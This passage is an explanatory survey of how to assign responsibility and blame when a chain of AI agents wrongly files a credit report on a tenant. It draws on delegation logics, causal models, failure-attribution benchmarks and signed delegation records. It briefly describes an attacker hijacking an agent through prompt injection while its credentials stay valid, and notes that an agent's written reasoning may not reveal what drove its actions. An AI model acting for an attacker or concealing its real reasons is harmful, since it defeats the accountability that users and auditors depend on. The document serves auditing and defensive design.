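Much of the disagreement arises because the two logics concern different things. STIT is about control, and it seems right about how much Mara had. As Tom's case shows, nothing she did guaranteed that B would read the ledger correctly. Norman and Reed's logic is about responsibility, and it separates being responsible for an action from performing it. People are often responsible for results they could not guarantee. A builder who hires a reliable roofer can't be certain the roofer will turn up, but is still responsible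 to the customer for the roof.

Independence is also less plausible for actions than for choices. Herzig and colleagues describe two people at a narrow door. Each can decide to go through, but they can't both succeed at once. Similarly, if the shared counter has one report left, B₁ and B₂ can both try to file, but only one can succeed.

Several logicians have looked for a compromise. In "bringing it about" logics, a related family without independence, a person can bring about two things together without bringing about each of them. The short proof of the maxim therefore fails, and some logicians who work with these logics reject the maxim itself. Nicolas Troquard suggests that if Mara brings it about that A brings something about, the two of them bring it about as a group. Another proposal uses separate operators for direct and indirect action, with only indirect action obeying the maxim.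 Under this proposal, C filed the reports directly, while B, A and Mara filed them indirectly. This seems the best fit for a chain of agents, because it identifies who acted last without excusing everyone else.

### Responsibility for a risk

Norman and Reed test their rules on a harder case, in which the delegate does something nobody ordered. A psychiatric consultant releases a patient from a secure ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family. They write F p for "p is true at some time in a possible future".

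| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S_consultant F (patient at home) | the consultant released the patient |
| 2 | F (patient at home) ≡ F S_patient (family murdered) | supposition |
| 3 | S_consultant F S_patient (family murdered) | lines 1 and 2, equivalents |
| 4 | S_consultant F (family murdered) | line 3, weaker axiom |
| 5 | F S_consultant (family murdered) | line 3, stronger axiom |

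Line 4 means that the consultant is responsible for the murder being possible. Line 5 means that in some possible future the consultant is responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think that line 4 fits a charge of professional negligence and line 5 a much more serious charge. They advise against the stronger axiom for many social systems, and argue that legal systems don't generally accept it. The stronger axiom is an extra assumption, while the weaker one follows from the rules already given, since the murder happens in any future in which the patient is responsible for it.

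The letting agency is in a similar position. By putting the chain into service, it made it possible for B to get a tenant who owed nothing reported. If such a report was possible exactly when the chain was running, the weaker axiom makes the agency responsible for the possibility of a wrong report. The stronger axiom would also imply that there is a possible future in which the agency is responsible for the wrong report itself.

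The step from line 1 to line 3 works only if line 2 is treated as a law of the situation, because the rule for equivalents requires a provable equivalence and line 2 is only a supposition about one patient. Norman and Reed accept that the consultant's blame depends on having known about the connection. Similarly, the letting agency's blame would depend on whether it knew, or should have known, that its agents might confuse tenants with the same name.

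The operator F also treats all possibilities alike, so a one-in-ten chance of a wrong report and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "possible". Without probabilities, the weaker axiom could make almost any employer responsible for the possibility of almost any mistake. The axiom usefully separates responsibility for a risk from responsibility for an act, but somebody still has to decide which risks were large enough to matter.

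### Groups, and failing to prevent something

An orchestrator often instructs several sub-agents at once, as when A tells B₁, B₂ and B₃ to check addresses against the ledger. Norman and Reed distinguish orders to every member of a group from orders that one member can fulfil, and give each kind a weaker and a stronger reading.

| Order | Weaker reading | Stronger reading |
|---|---|---|
| "All of you, check" | each is responsible for checking | each is also responsible for the others' checking |
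| "One of you, check" | at least one of them is responsible | each is responsible for at least one of them checking |

Norman and Reed illustrate the first kind with two employees, Alice and John, whose timesheets are due. On the weaker reading, Alice has done everything required of her once she submits her own. On the stronger reading, she is also responsible for John submitting his. For the second kind, the weaker reading is nearly useless, because if nobody prepares a presentation that either of them could have prepared, neither has individually failed. On the stronger reading, each is responsible for seeing that somebody prepares it. They also allow for tasks that require a minimum number of people, such as a meeting that at least two of three people must attend.

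The stronger reading has a side effect that they don't discuss. Suppose B₁ checks the addresses while B₂ and B₃ make sure that one of the three is doing it. The addresses get checked whichever agent does the work, and responsibility extends to logical consequences, so all three are responsible for the addresses being checked. Assigning responsibility this way may encourage members to look out for each other, but it is a poor way to find out who did what.

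*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) warns of a related problem, a "circle of blame", which can arise when a group is held responsible because its members could together have prevented an outcome. The paper instead looks for an individual who is responsible for somebody's being responsible, or for that person's being responsible in turn, and so on. It proves that when n agents decide one after another, n levels are enough to leave no gap, so Mara, A, B and C would need at most four. Norman and Reed's logic can also express such nested responsibilities, but the maxim turns each into ordinary responsibility for the outcome.

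An agent can also contribute to harm by doing nothing. Norman and Reed discuss a case based on an example of Belnap's. Somebody throws a mud pie at a girl called Autumn Jane, who has made sure that preventing this is not her responsibility. Norman and Reed think this doesn't make her responsible for the throwing. In standard STIT logics, refraining from refraining from doing something generally amounts to doing it, but they accept this only for a person's own actions.

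The outside company could be in a similar position if its contract excluded any duty to check names. On Norman and Reed's view, it would be responsible for not having that duty, but this alone would not make it responsible for wrong reports. The category of passive responsibility in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) fits better. The paper extends STIT with knowledge and intentions, and separates active responsibility, for bringing about an outcome, from passive responsibility, for allowing one that the agent could to some extent have prevented. C could have asked B for a second identifier before filing the report, so it would be at least a candidate for passive responsibility.

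### What the delegator believes and wants

The logics so far describe the parties' orders and strategies, but Norman and Reed give little attention to what the parties believe or intend. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argue that delegation always involves both a task and the goal it is meant to serve. Norman and Reed reply that people can delegate an act without mentioning its purpose, or an outcome without choosing the means.

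*Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007) turns Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory into formulas that combine STIT with beliefs and preferences. It distinguishes two kinds of delegation. In active delegation, x wants y to bring something about, doesn't believe that it has already happened or that it will happen without y, and believes that y won't do it unless x does something. In passive delegation, x also wants y to do it, but thinks it possible that y will do it whatever x does now. Mara actively delegates to A, because she expects no reports unless she gives an instruction. The lender may passively delegate to C, since it benefits from reports that C would file anyway.

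Lorini and colleagues prove that an active delegator intends the delegate to bring about the result, while a passive one does not. This also avoids the difficulty with STIT, because Mara can intend that A see to the reports even though she can't guarantee it. When B sends Tom's record to C, B would count as an active delegator of that report if it has beliefs and preferences at all. Mara had no intention about Tom, so responsibility can again be traced back only as far as B.

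Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, add the missing link to permission. They treat delegation as a kind of speech, like promising or ordering, and give it six conditions:

- The delegator intends the delegate to perform the action in order to achieve some goal.
- The delegator thinks that this is possible.
- The delegator intends to tell the delegate of this reliance.
- The delegator intends to tell the delegate that it now has permission.
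- The delegator has the power to grant that permission.
- The action was forbidden to the delegate beforehand.

A car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car meets all six conditions. A stronger version covers orders that the delegate can't refuse, and it replaces permission with obligation in the last three conditions.

B fails the fifth condition because it had no power to permit a report on a tenant who owed nothing, so on this account it did not successfully delegate the report on Tom. But the sixth condition seems too strict. If C already had permission to report Ana on behalf of another landlord, B couldn't delegate that report to C, however clearly it asked. It might be better to require only that the delegate needs permission and has it by the time it acts.

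### Whether the operator applies to an AI agent

All the formulas above treat A, B and C the same way as Mara. This may be a mistake. Norman and Reed say S and T capture the idea that an agent is responsible for "its own volition", and it is doubtful that B has any volition.

The definitions arguably cover AI agents because they rely mostly on behaviour. Whole-hearted satisfaction requires a strategy and actions that follow it. An agent that plans a series of reports, retries when a request fails and stops when the task is complete seems to meet this description. Norman and Reed had software agents in mind from the start. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) weakens the requirement further by reducing responsibility to initiative, meaning that a role in an organisation has the job of getting something done. Software can fill such a role without having intentions in any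 deeper sense.

Even on this modest reading, current agents may not always qualify. Whole-hearted satisfaction requires the agent to have a suitable strategy at every moment after the order. If an agent loses one of Mara's limits when it summarises its instructions, it no longer has a strategy for the task she set.

The opposing argument is that the operator was meant for parties with purposes. Lorini and colleagues call delegation "intrinsically an intentional notion". Longin and Nguyen go further and make it an axiom that an agent does something only if it chose to do it. This axiom implies that C chose to report Tom. That is true in the limited sense that C selected the action, but it would be misleading to conclude that C meant to report someone who owed nothing. Even this limited sense of choice can be hard to verify, because a model's written plan may not reliably show what produced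 its actions.

The choice of who counts as a party affects who is responsible for the report on Tom. If A, B and C are parties, responsibility stops at B, a program that can't apologise or pay. If only people and organisations can be parties, B's request to C counts as an act of the letting agency and C's filing as an act of the outside company. Under the same rules and facts, responsibility then reaches the agency, because it asked for the report.

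## Finding which agent caused the harm

Norman and Reed's rules make B and C responsible for the report on Tom, but we need an account of causes to connect that report to the €6,000 he lost. Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

### Too many causes, or too few

B's misreading, Mara's grant and the lender's decision all pass the test. C's failure to check may also pass, and A's choice of B may too, since A could have read the ledger itself. The test therefore identifies up to five causes and gives no way to rank them.

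The verdicts on C and A depend on what would have happened if they had acted differently. If C had asked for a second identifier, B would probably have sent Tom's address, because the faulty record already contained Tom's details. To catch the mistake, C would have had to get B to look up the debt again. A's choice of B made a difference only if A, or another agent in B's place, would have read the ledger correctly. If they all run on the same model as B, they might have made the same mistake.

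The but-for test has the opposite problem when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose A gives the job to two sub-agents, B₁ and B₂. Both misread the ledger, confuse the tenants and send C a record on Tom, and C files a report if it receives at least one record. C would still have reported Tom if only one of them had made the mistake, so under the test neither mistake counts as a cause. Mara's grant still does, even though it was reasonable.

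### Causes in structural models

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles such cases, which Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. An investigator describes the situation with variables, and with equations that state how some variables affect others. Let M₁ be 1 if B₁ confuses the tenants and 0 if it doesn't, let M₂ do the same for B₂, and let R be 1 if C reports Tom. One mistake is enough, so

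R = max(M₁, M₂)

If C filed only when it had received both records, the equation would be R = min(M₁, M₂), and both mistakes would be necessary. The equations work in one direction. Changing M₁ can change R, but if somebody blocks the report, forcing R to 0, B₁ has still misread the ledger.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a version of the definition in which an event X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

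- X and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on X. If X stays as it was, the outcome still happens under that contingency, even when variables on the path from X to the outcome keep their actual values.
- X includes nothing superfluous.

B₁'s mistake qualifies, because R depends on M₁ under the contingency that B₂ reads the ledger correctly. B₂'s mistake qualifies for the same reason.

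The choice of variables can change which actions count as causes. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model covers only the throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is. Similarly, if C used B₁'s record and discarded B₂'s as a duplicate, only B₁'s mistake counts as a cause in a model that includes which record C used.

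Halpern considers this an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. But it also gives each party a reason to propose its own model. The outside company would presumably prefer a model with no variable for C's check, because in such a model the missing check cannot be a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also measure how close each cause came to being decisive. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

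1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Anything that passes the but-for test has k = 0 and degree 1, and anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Suppose C files a report only if at least two of three checking agents approve it, and all three approve the report on Tom. No single refusal would have stopped the report. If one agent had refused, each of the other two approvals would have been decisive, so k = 1 and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Now suppose eleven agents approve a report that needs six approvals. Five others would have to refuse before any one approval became decisive, so k = 5 and each agent has degree 1/6. In both cases k is the number of spare approvals, so if the rule had required all eleven, k would be 0 and each agent would have degree 1.

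These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Three degrees of 1/2 add up to 1.5, and eleven degrees of 1/6 add up to almost 2. They also do not help much with Tom's original chain, where B's misreading, Mara's grant and the lender's decision all have degree 1.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure that dilutes responsibility in this way matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate it. But if all eleven agents approved the report without looking at the ledger, each was as careless as a lone approver would have been, and it would be odd to excuse one because ten others did the same. The letting agency could also lower every approver's degree of responsibility by adding more approvers while still requiring only six approvals.

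The calculation also assumes that each approval could have gone differently on its own. If the eleven agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, whatever misled one probably misled them all. A better model would include a variable for that shared error, and the error would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Dilution therefore seems acceptable for measuring how close an approval came to being decisive, but not for reducing blame. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need.

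### What each party expected, and what care would have cost

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. When they all fire and the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

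Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of avoiding the harm. The blameworthiness of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, is

(P(a) − P(a′)) × (N − c)/N

Here P(a) is the probability, as judged beforehand, that a leads to the harm, and c is how much more a′ costs than a. If either P(a) − P(a′) or c is negative, it counts as zero. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the party. A party's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative it had.

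These figures are invented, with N = 100. The information available to B shows that two tenants have the same name, so if B doesn't compare addresses, it has an even chance of choosing the wrong tenant. C's only information is that about one in 200 of B's records is wrong.

| Alternative | Chance of a wrong report | Chance with the alternative | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
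| B compares addresses | 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.485 |
| C questions every record | 0.5% | 0.1% | 20 | 0.004 × 0.80 = 0.0032 |
| C files nothing | 0.5% | 0% | 90 | 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005 |

B comes out about 150 times as blameworthy as C, which fits common sense much better than giving both of them degree 1. But this ratio depends on what C should have expected. If the outside company ought to have known that rent ledgers contain many namesakes, 0.5% is too low. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can use the beliefs a party ought to have had instead of its actual ones. This also makes it usable for AI agents, because we can use what the letting agency should have believed about B without settling whether B has beliefs.

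In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov (2018) considers a party blameworthy only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. C knew one sure way to avoid wrongly reporting Tom, which was to file nothing. Because the condition doesn't account for the drawbacks of filing nothing, it excuses C less than one might expect.

Individual blameworthiness can also nearly disappear in a group. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more people overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and therefore overfishes too. Each has a blameworthiness close to zero because he believes his restraint would have made almost no difference, although together they destroyed the fishery.

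Friedenberg and Halpern first work out the group's blameworthiness from what its members could have achieved by coordinating and what they would have had to give up to do so. They then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount by which its joining raises the group's blameworthiness, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

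Suppose the three approvers can coordinate without effort. Stopping the report takes two refusals, so the group's blameworthiness jumps from 0 to 1 when the second member joins. Each agent joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. The eleven approvers get 1/11 each. These are true shares because they add up to 1, but adding approvers dilutes each agent's share even more than before, and requiring all eleven approvals would no longer prevent this. Friedenberg and Halpern also limit each agent to one action and leave sequences of actions for later work, so their method doesn't yet cover an exchange in which C questions a record and B replies.

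### Locating failures in teams of agents

Applying these definitions requires knowing the equations, but after a real failure, investigators have at best a log of what the agents did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing who caused an outcome along a chain of agents as a largely unsolved problem.

Researchers usually test methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. People designed the team behind 58 of the runs, and software assembled the teams behind the other 126. Experts labelled each run with the agent and step responsible, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Several steps may pass this but-for test, and choosing the earliest is a convention, not a finding about what caused the failure.

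The original methods had a model read the whole log at once, judge it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares these with newer methods, including EMFA, which the paper introduces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these methods. *AgenTracer* is a small model trained on reruns and deliberately inserted faults, and CHIEF organises the log into a graph of causes.

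| Method | Agent, designed team | Step, designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA starts from the visible failure and works backwards, tracing which earlier steps supplied the information each step used. It then follows errors forward, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and selects up to four candidates for the cause. Finally, it uses a model to assess which repair would have made the run succeed. Accuracy has improved a lot since 2025, but EMFA still fails to identify the step responsible in half to two-thirds of cases. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A stronger model might do better, although three newer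 open-weight models did worse in the same system.

The expert labels are also open to doubt. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. The paper attributes the models' low scores mainly to the assumption that each failure has a single cause. When models answered several times, their range of explanations closely matched the experts'. This suggests that models and experts have similar opinions, but it doesn't show that either found the cause.

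*Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps the run only if it then fails, so the faulty step is known without relying on opinion. This produced 12,326 failures. However, inserted errors can be easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read one step at a time found them in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. GPT-4.1 reached only 58.8% in one of those systems. Faulty steps can also be guessed from their position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the first step, or always the last, is a strong strategy on every benchmark examined.

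### Rerunning the chain with one step changed

Investigators can also test a counterfactual by rerunning the system instead of imagining the result. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for single coding agents. They restarted an agent many times from different points in a failed run and measured how often it succeeded. A fall in the success rate from one point to the next shows which steps made failure more likely. Dividing each fall by the success rate at the start gives shares of responsibility that add up to 1.

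Suppose a chain like Mara's starts with a 90% chance of handling Tom's case correctly. After B mixes up the tenants, the chance falls to 20% rather than zero, because C sometimes questions a record. It falls to zero once C files the report. B's share of the total drop is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and C's is 0.2/0.9, or 22%.

Four leading models read the logs of 47 failed runs and named 162 faulty steps. The success rate did not fall at 107 of those steps, and only seven were the decisive step. Restarting at the point Shen and colleagues had measured raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step chosen by a model lowered it slightly.

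This doesn't prove that the models were wrong about what counts as a mistake, because the method compares an agent with its own usual behaviour. If B always confused tenants with the same name, the success rate would already be 20% before B read the ledger, and B's share would be zero. If A sometimes chose a more careful agent, the rate would fall to 20% when A chose B. If A always chose B, the rate would be 20% from the start, and C's filing would get the whole share, 0.2/0.2, although B made the mistake.

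Rerunning also takes a lot of computation and is often impossible. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns per failure, and could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, excluding any whose replayed output or files did not match the original. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one rerun in which C questions the record is weak evidence. Investigators need enough reruns to compare rates, so the but-for test becomes a question of probability.

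Comparing restored copies of a run only with one another can miss differences from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. With a model that runs on another company's servers, investigators may be unable to control the randomness at all.

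In Tom's case, conditions have also changed since the original run. The namesake may have paid, the bureau already holds the entry, and the outside company may have updated C. Investigators would need a copy of the ledger as it was then, and a simulated bureau so that the test didn't file another report. They would also have to restart from a point before B wrote the record. If they corrected only what C reads and left B's faulty record in the files, they would be testing a situation that could never have occurred.

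### Shares fixed in advance

*Safe Bilevel Delegation* (Sun, 2026) proposes deriving each agent's share of responsibility from how much authority it received, which requires no reruns. Every handover has a delegation degree α, ranging from 0, where the delegate only makes recommendations, to 1, where it acts without review. The system learns how much weight to give safety over efficiency in each situation, then chooses a delegate and a degree that keep the probability of an unsafe delegation below a set limit.

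Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the degrees for the handovers to A, B and C. The accountability weights are

- A: α₁(1 − α₂)
- B: α₁α₂(1 − α₃)
- C: α₁α₂α₃

With degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, A gets a weight of 0.18, and B and C get 0.36 each. Sun states that the weights add up to 1, but these add up to 0.9. The sum always equals α₁, so it is 1 only if the first handover is complete. The natural fix is to give Mara the remaining 0.1 for the authority she kept.

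The framework assumes that somebody can assign a number to each handover and list in advance which delegations are safe, and that the mix of tasks stays the same. One of its main theorems, that giving safety more weight leads to safer choices, depends on an assumption that nearly restates it. Sun plans tests on medical, financial and educational data but reports no results yet. The framework also explicitly excludes cases where a sub-agent carries out a safely delegated task in an unsafe way, which fairly describes what B did.

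In Mara's chain nobody reviewed anything, so all three degrees are 1. A and B then get no weight, and C gets all of it. The result would be the same if A had given B the wrong instructions or an intruder had altered the record, because the formula contains only the degrees. If an organisation used these weights to assign blame, A and B could avoid all blame by delegating everything.

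## What records of a chain can and cannot prove

Whether investigators read a log or rerun the agents, they depend on what somebody recorded at the time. To explain the report on Tom, they need to know who approved the handover to each agent, what limits came with the approval, what instructions and data the agent received, what it produced, and which company ran it.

Many organisations could not supply a complete record of a chain. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and products for identifying agents, cites an industry survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between agents. The survey also found that 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, so their logs may not show which agent did what.

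### Valid credentials, agreed handovers and reasons

A valid credential shows that it was signed with the issuer's key and has not expired, but not that anybody agreed to a particular handover, because a thief with the key could produce the same signature. Proof of agreement requires more, such as a signature from each party on a statement describing that handover.

Proof that an agent received authority does not prove that a later request is genuine or permitted. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: evidence that authority passed to an agent, evidence that a particular request satisfies the policy, and evidence of what the agent then did. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a valid authorization passed along a chain does not authenticate the request that carries it. Someone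 could attach C's real grant to a forged report, so C needs to sign each report as well.

None of this explains why an agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues describe an attacker who uses prompt injection to hijack an agent running on hardware that protects its code from tampering. The hardware correctly certifies the code and the agent's credentials are valid, but the agent is working for the attacker. B's record on Tom could pass the same checks even though B confused two people. Even a log of B's written reasoning may not show what led to the mistake.

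### Linking a person to an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outsider, such as the credit bureau, to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using.

The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who a user is. It links three things:

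- The user's identity, which can be as simple as a work email account.
- The agent's identity, with a unique identifier and properties such as its known limitations.
- A signed delegation, which connects the two and states what the agent may do and in what context.

Recording an agent's limitations in its credentials could be useful. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can. The agent cannot process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning. If the credentials had included the limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. Similarly, the bureau might have asked for confirmation of Tom's debt if C's credentials had shown that C could not see the rent ledger.

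Mara's delegation to A covers only the first handover, however. The bureau deals with C, so it also needs records of the other two.

### Limits and confirmation at each handover

The "act" claim in an OAuth token lists the agents in a chain but not their limits, and the authorization server writes it alone. Liu and colleagues add a record of each handover between agents. With simplified identifiers and policy, and without the time, B's handover to C might look like this:

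```
{
  "delegator_id": "agent-B",
  "delegatee_id": "agent-C",
  "scope": "report",
  "delegated_policy": "at most 10 reports, until Friday",
  "operation_summary": "Report tenants in arrears",
  "root_evidence_ref": "mara-consent-17",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

A second record would cover A's handover to B. Mara's grant to A has no record of its own, but the reference "mara-consent-17" points to evidence of her consent.

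If only the authorization server signed, it could record a handover that B never made. B's signature prevents this and also makes it hard for B's operator to deny a real handover. But the draft only recommends B's signature, and the fields for scope and policy are optional, so a record can comply with the draft while omitting both of its main additions.

The record can show that B gave C the work. C doesn't sign, so the record can't show that the outside company accepted the work, although C's use of the token is some evidence that the company did.

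The draft is also unclear about chains that cross company boundaries. In one passage, the receiver checks each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving company's server signs the earlier records again, so that a single key verifies them all. Under the second approach, the bureau would have to rely on the last server's record of what happened earlier, unless the delegating agents had signed too.

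Such a record can fall far short of proving what a person wanted. In an example from the draft, a user approves "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and two handovers later an agent is checking a shop's stock. The token includes a note that the user mentioned only the cart and a "medium" rating for the stretch in meaning. An investigator could see who extended the task and when, but would still have to judge whether the user would have agreed.

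The draft has little official standing so far. Its first version, dated 6 June 2026, appears to be the only one, and it expires on 8 December 2026. In July the IETF, which develops internet standards, listed it on its website as an individual submission, with no sign that a working group had adopted it. The method the draft uses to carry identity between companies is further along. IETF (2026) invited final comments, until 11 May, on making that method a proposed standard.

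### Signatures from both companies

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) starts with two questions an investigator would ask: which company released this exact text, and did the company before it in the chain authorize the handover?

To answer the first, the software that hosts an agent computes a hash of each output, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It signs the hash together with the company's name, the time and an expiry date, using a key that the AI model never holds. If the letting agency later claimed that B had sent C the correct tenant's details, an investigator could hash that version and see that it did not match the signed hash.

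To answer the second, both companies sign every handover between them. They sign the same statement, which contains a hash of the earlier agent's record and all the details in the later agent's record. For B's handover to C, the agency and the outside company would both sign, so neither could then change B's or C's record unnoticed.

Within one company, a single signature is enough, so the agency could rewrite the records of A and B at any time before the outside company signed the next handover. This weakness matters in Tom's case because the mistake arose inside the agency.

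The design is meant to work even if an attacker controls the agents, their tools and the network, and steals one company's key. It relies on the signing software, the list of approved companies and the program that checks the records. A thief with the outside company's key could try to make it look as if the agency had ordered a false report. Liu and Yu show that two simpler designs would accept this forgery because only the later company signs. Their design rejects it unless the thief can also forge the agency's signature, so it fails if both keys are stolen or the two companies collude.

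They tested the three designs with 27,000 deliberately altered records, and none passed verification. As they acknowledge, this mainly shows that the software follows its own rules. In a live test, one agent used A2A to pass a task to another, which used a tool and wrote an answer with a language model. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification and took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without records. On three Amazon servers, all 1,000 valid chains passed, at about five milliseconds per check. The researchers ran every service themselves, so the tests don't show whether rival companies would cooperate. The earlier company also has to be online to sign, and if it refuses or takes too long, the handover fails.

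| What an investigator needs | South and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the handover | the user | the server, and ideally the delegating agent | both companies, if the handover crosses between them |
| Limits | yes | optional | optional |
| What the agent received | no | an optional short summary | a hash of the previous agent's output |
| What it produced | no | no | a hash |
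| Who ran it | the agent's identity and properties | an identifier for the agent | the company's name |

Even with all three designs in use, the signatures could prove only that B sent a record combining Tom's details with a debt. An investigator would still need the ledger to see that the debt was someone else's. "Approved" also doesn't necessarily mean that a person reviewed the handover, because software can sign thousands of them without anyone at either company looking.

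### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log identifies the parties behind each action. Both trace the action back from the agent that acted towards the person at the start of the chain, stopping at the first gap in the log. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the trace reaches the person. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties recovered, counting the agent that acted and, if the trace reaches them, the person.

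Tom's case includes these four actions: A sends a reminder, B reads the ledger, B writes the record on Tom, and C files the report. Their full chains contain two, three, three and four parties, so a perfect log has a depth of 12/4 = 3. If the log omits A's handover to B, the reminder still leads back through A to Mara, but B's two actions lead back only to B, and C's report leads back through C only as far as B. Completeness is then 1/4, and depth is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5.

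| Missing handover | Completeness | Depth | C's report leads back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 | Mara |
| Mara to A | 0% | 2 | A |
| A to B | 25% | 1.5 | B |
| B to C | 75% | 2.25 | C |

The log in the last row scores best of the three incomplete ones, but it is the worst for Tom. An investigator can trace three of the four actions back to Mara, but the trace of the harmful one stops at C, and the investigator might never learn that B wrote the record. A company that reports these averages should also report them separately for the actions most likely to hurt someone.

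Even a complete record of the chain is not enough to check whether the agents followed the rules. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits information a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. Mara's agents were allowed to report only tenants in arrears. If the log records that B read the ledger but not which row it used, nobody can tell from the log whether the report on Tom complied.

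*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes that systems record which limits applied to each action, where the system checked them, and the result. But in Tom's case, such a record might show that every check passed, because none tested whether he owed rent.

Nian and colleagues report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from a model. These security flaws are only indirect evidence about record-keeping, but a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

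A program that checks and signs a record of every tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds and blocked all 48 test attacks. It recorded which agent made each call, but only part of the chain behind that agent.

In the third, the researchers hid statistical signals in the agents' word choices so that an investigator could tell which agent wrote which text without a log. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, the method attributed only 22% to 24% to the right agent, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That level of accuracy might help an investigator decide where to look, but it is far too low for assigning blame.

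The same group built all three tools, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### Proof of a person's authorization three handovers away

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that, at the third or fourth handover, no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which person had authorized which agent to take which action. C is at the third handover from Mara, so the claim applies to Tom's case.

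Later designs can provide much of this proof. The OAuth draft can link C's token to evidence of Mara's consent, and Liu and Yu's signatures can show that both companies accepted the handover to C. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes tokens that the bureau could trace back to a trusted starting point and verify without contacting a server. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* adds signed requests at every hop without changing the core of A2A. Combined, these designs could probably prove that an unbroken series of grants led from Mara to C's request.

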